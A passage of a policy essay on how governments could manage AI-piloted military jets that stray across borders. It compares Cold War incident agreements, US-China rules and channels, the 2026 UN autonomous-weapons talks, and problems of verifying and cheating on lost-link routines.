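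A digital signature would make the beacon's signal hard to fake. The owner would give the neighbour a public code for checking signatures and keep the private code that creates them, so no third country could pass off its own drone as the stray. But the signature would prove only who sent the message, and the neighbour would still have to trust the owner's claim that the weapons were locked. The beacon also has to work with equipment the neighbour already uses, which requires some agreement in advance.

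### Agreements that assume a crew

In the 1960s American and Soviet forces harassed each other at close range at sea, and some encounters were deadly. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber flew low past the aircraft carrier USS *Essex* and then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing the bomber's crew. Four years later the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It requires ships to stay well clear of each other and forbids them to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at passing ships. Aircraft commanders must approach the other side's forces with "the greatest caution and prudence", and may not simulate attacks or perform aerobatics over ships. Each side warns of dangerous activities several days ahead, and the two navies meet every year to review incidents.

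Software could follow most of these rules, but the agreement defines aircraft as manned military craft, so it doesn't cover a CCA. It also applies only on and over the high seas. In February 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in Black Sea waters that Moscow claimed as its own. The two governments disagreed about the right of passage there.

The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which more than 20 navies adopted in Qingdao in April 2014, is voluntary. It gives ships and naval aircraft common radio channels, standard phrases and basic manoeuvring rules. Under the code, commanders should also avoid aiming weapons or fire-control radars at others, or shining lights into a ship's bridge or an aircraft's cockpit. The radio calls and light signals depend on someone noticing and replying. Because the phrases are standard, navies could turn them into digital messages for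 software to exchange, but they would have to agree on the format.

The United States and China added an annex on air encounters to their bilateral voluntary rules in September 2015. Their pilots are supposed to keep a safe distance, identify themselves by radio, avoid reckless manoeuvres and refrain from rude language or gestures. The annex leaves the safe distance largely to the pilots' judgment, but the programmers of an uncrewed jet would need to set a specific distance. The jet also may not answer the radio. Human pilots have complied poorly, according to the Pentagon, which counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023.

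The 1989 US-Soviet agreement on dangerous military activities covered forces that entered the other side's territory because of force majeure or unintentional actions by personnel. It committed both governments to resolving such incidents peacefully, set out radio frequencies and signals for making contact, and restricted harmful interference with command networks. A modern version would also need to mention entries caused by software.

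India and Pakistan agreed in 1991 to keep combat aircraft at least 10 km from each other's airspace and to investigate accidental violations promptly. India and China adopted a 10 km limit for the Line of Actual Control in 1996. Either side can check these distance limits by radar, and a geofence can apply them. But 10 km is too little for an AI-piloted jet, because even a one-minute lost-link countdown requires a margin of roughly 20 to 27 km. The 1996 limit is also measured from a line whose location is disputed.

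### An incidents agreement for autonomous systems

*AI and International Stability* (2021), a CNAS report by Horowitz and Scharre, proposed an international autonomous incidents agreement modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. Governments would agree on rules for how their autonomous ships and aircraft behave around other countries' forces. The report also suggested marking autonomous systems so that others could recognise them, and keeping them out of certain areas.

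Such an agreement would have to be more exact than its predecessor. A human captain can decide what "well clear" means in fog, and two captains who misjudge each other can talk. With AI pilots, governments would have to settle in advance which aircraft gives way. For an aircraft out of contact, they could agree on one recognisable routine, such as switching on a beacon, locking weapons, flying to a known holding point on the owner's side of the border and then going home. If the neighbour already had the coordinates of that point, a jet circling there would worry it less.

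Governments could sign the agreement without first settling how much autonomy is acceptable in weapons, because the rules would cover how aircraft behave in an encounter. But an aircraft that has strayed because of false position data might break those rules, so the agreement would also need a way to report violations.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is broader and much less specific. The United States launched it in February 2023 and revised it that November. States that endorse it promise legal reviews, rigorous testing, trained personnel and safeguards against serious failures, including a way to deactivate systems, which the Pentagon's AI principles also include. Because the declaration covers military AI in general, it applies to errors in navigation as well as in targeting.

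More than 50 states had endorsed the declaration by late 2024, but China and Russia had not. It is not legally binding, and it does not specify distances aircraft should keep, signals they should use, or a procedure for reporting incidents to neighbouring states. It may lead air forces to test their jets more carefully, which would indirectly help their neighbours.

### The US-China incident channel

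On 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced an incident-reporting channel with China and a dialogue on "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. China's version of the text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), refers to "AI incidents". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that the two governments were still developing the channel on 12 November and intended it for incidents involving each country's models.

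It is unclear whether a stray AI-piloted jet would count as an incident under the planned US-China channel. Experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* gave the examples of AI agents breaking into computer systems or accidentally shutting down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, said the governments would have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. A warning about a jet crossing a border has to arrive within minutes, so the telephone link between the two defence ministries suits it better than a new office of AI specialists.

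A telephone link fails if one side refuses to answer. After the United States shot down the Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In August 2022, China had also cancelled regular military talks on maritime safety in protest at the US House Speaker's visit to Taiwan. A government could close the AI channel for similar political reasons. Automatic messages between air-defence centres would be harder to withhold in anger, though a government could still switch them off.

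According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Chinese officials at talks in Switzerland in 2024 dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to US export controls. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said Beijing tends to see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Even so, the two governments agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. An agreement to report stray aircraft might be easier to accept than a limit, because both sides could still build the aircraft.

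### What the UN talks decided

The main UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. The talks began with a mandate in 2013, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. They are about attack, so they apply only partly to the movement of an AI-piloted jet.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft from the convention's group of governmental experts, described a lethal autonomous weapon system much like US policy does, as one that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. A jet that flies itself but needs a human to release its missiles would not fit that description, even if it strayed across a border.

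Under the draft, states using weapons that fit the description were to limit the duration and geographical scope of an operation and keep the weapon within "a defined perimeter". They were also to prevent it from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human involvement, and to ensure that people could deactivate it in time or that it could deactivate or destroy itself. An aircraft that destroyed itself would still leave wreckage. The stated purpose of the perimeter was to protect civilians, and a government could draw it to include land that a neighbour also claimed.

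None of this was final, and later versions were weaker in several respects. Another limit, in the same paragraph as the perimeter, had confined autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as radars and warships, but it was gone from the draft by July 2026. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross asked for that limit to be restored but did not mention the perimeter.

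The experts adopted their report by consensus on 5 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the final text keeps a requirement for human control and judgment. Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening it. The text lost its references to predictability and reliability, and its scope was narrowed from international law to international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. The narrower scope matters for a stray jet because the rule against flying over another state's territory without permission is not part of humanitarian law, and most of the crossings that worry border states would happen in peacetime.

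In a preparatory meeting the following week, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. Russia repeated its opposition to new restrictions.

At the review conference that ended on 21 November 2026, members agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). They did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reported. The experts will recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, so a treaty remains possible, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) explains.

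About 100 countries backed binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Since any member can block a decision, support from a large majority may not be enough. Governments could adopt a stronger treaty elsewhere, but the states that build these jets might not join it. A treaty limited to weapons that choose their own targets would not cover an armed jet with locked missiles, which would need separate agreements about airspace.

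### Verification and cheating

Critics of such agreements point out that inspectors cannot verify limits set in software. Fujimoto and Benz contrast AI with nuclear weapons. Inspectors under a 1987 missile treaty could tell two similar-looking Soviet missiles apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off, but no comparable instrument can show what an AI system will do. Few air forces would let a rival see their jets' code, and even if one did, an update could change the code that night.

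Incident agreements can partly avoid this problem by regulating behaviour that a neighbour can observe. Radar operators can check whether a jet stayed 30 km from the border, switched on its beacon and flew to the agreed holding point without knowing how its software made those choices. The 1972 agreement had no inspectors, but each navy could see what the other's ships did and complain about it at the next annual meeting. However, observers can't confirm that missiles are locked, and they can detect a bad lost-link routine only after a link has failed. Fujimoto and Benz favour confidence-building measures, which use openness and cooperation to reduce risk without limiting weapons.

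A government could also cheat by deliberately sending a jet across the border and making it transmit the agreed lost-link signal. The neighbour would have reason to doubt the signal, because a government can easily deny that a crossing was deliberate. The agreement can make cheating less useful by requiring a jet that sends the signal to leave at once by the shortest safe route and to accept an escort. A spy flight that has to turn round within a minute collects little intelligence. Repeated use would also look suspicious. If an air force normally has one genuine stray a year, the chance of four or more in a year is about 2 per cent, though a software fault shared by many jets could also cause that many accidental crossings.

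Air forces object that a rival who knows the agreed lost-contact routine can exploit it, for example by jamming a patrol to send it home. They can reduce this risk by disclosing only the peacetime routine for a strip along the border and keeping wartime settings secret. The neighbour would then know what to expect in peacetime, but in a crisis it would be unsure whether the settings had changed, and radar could show a change only after a jet lost contact.
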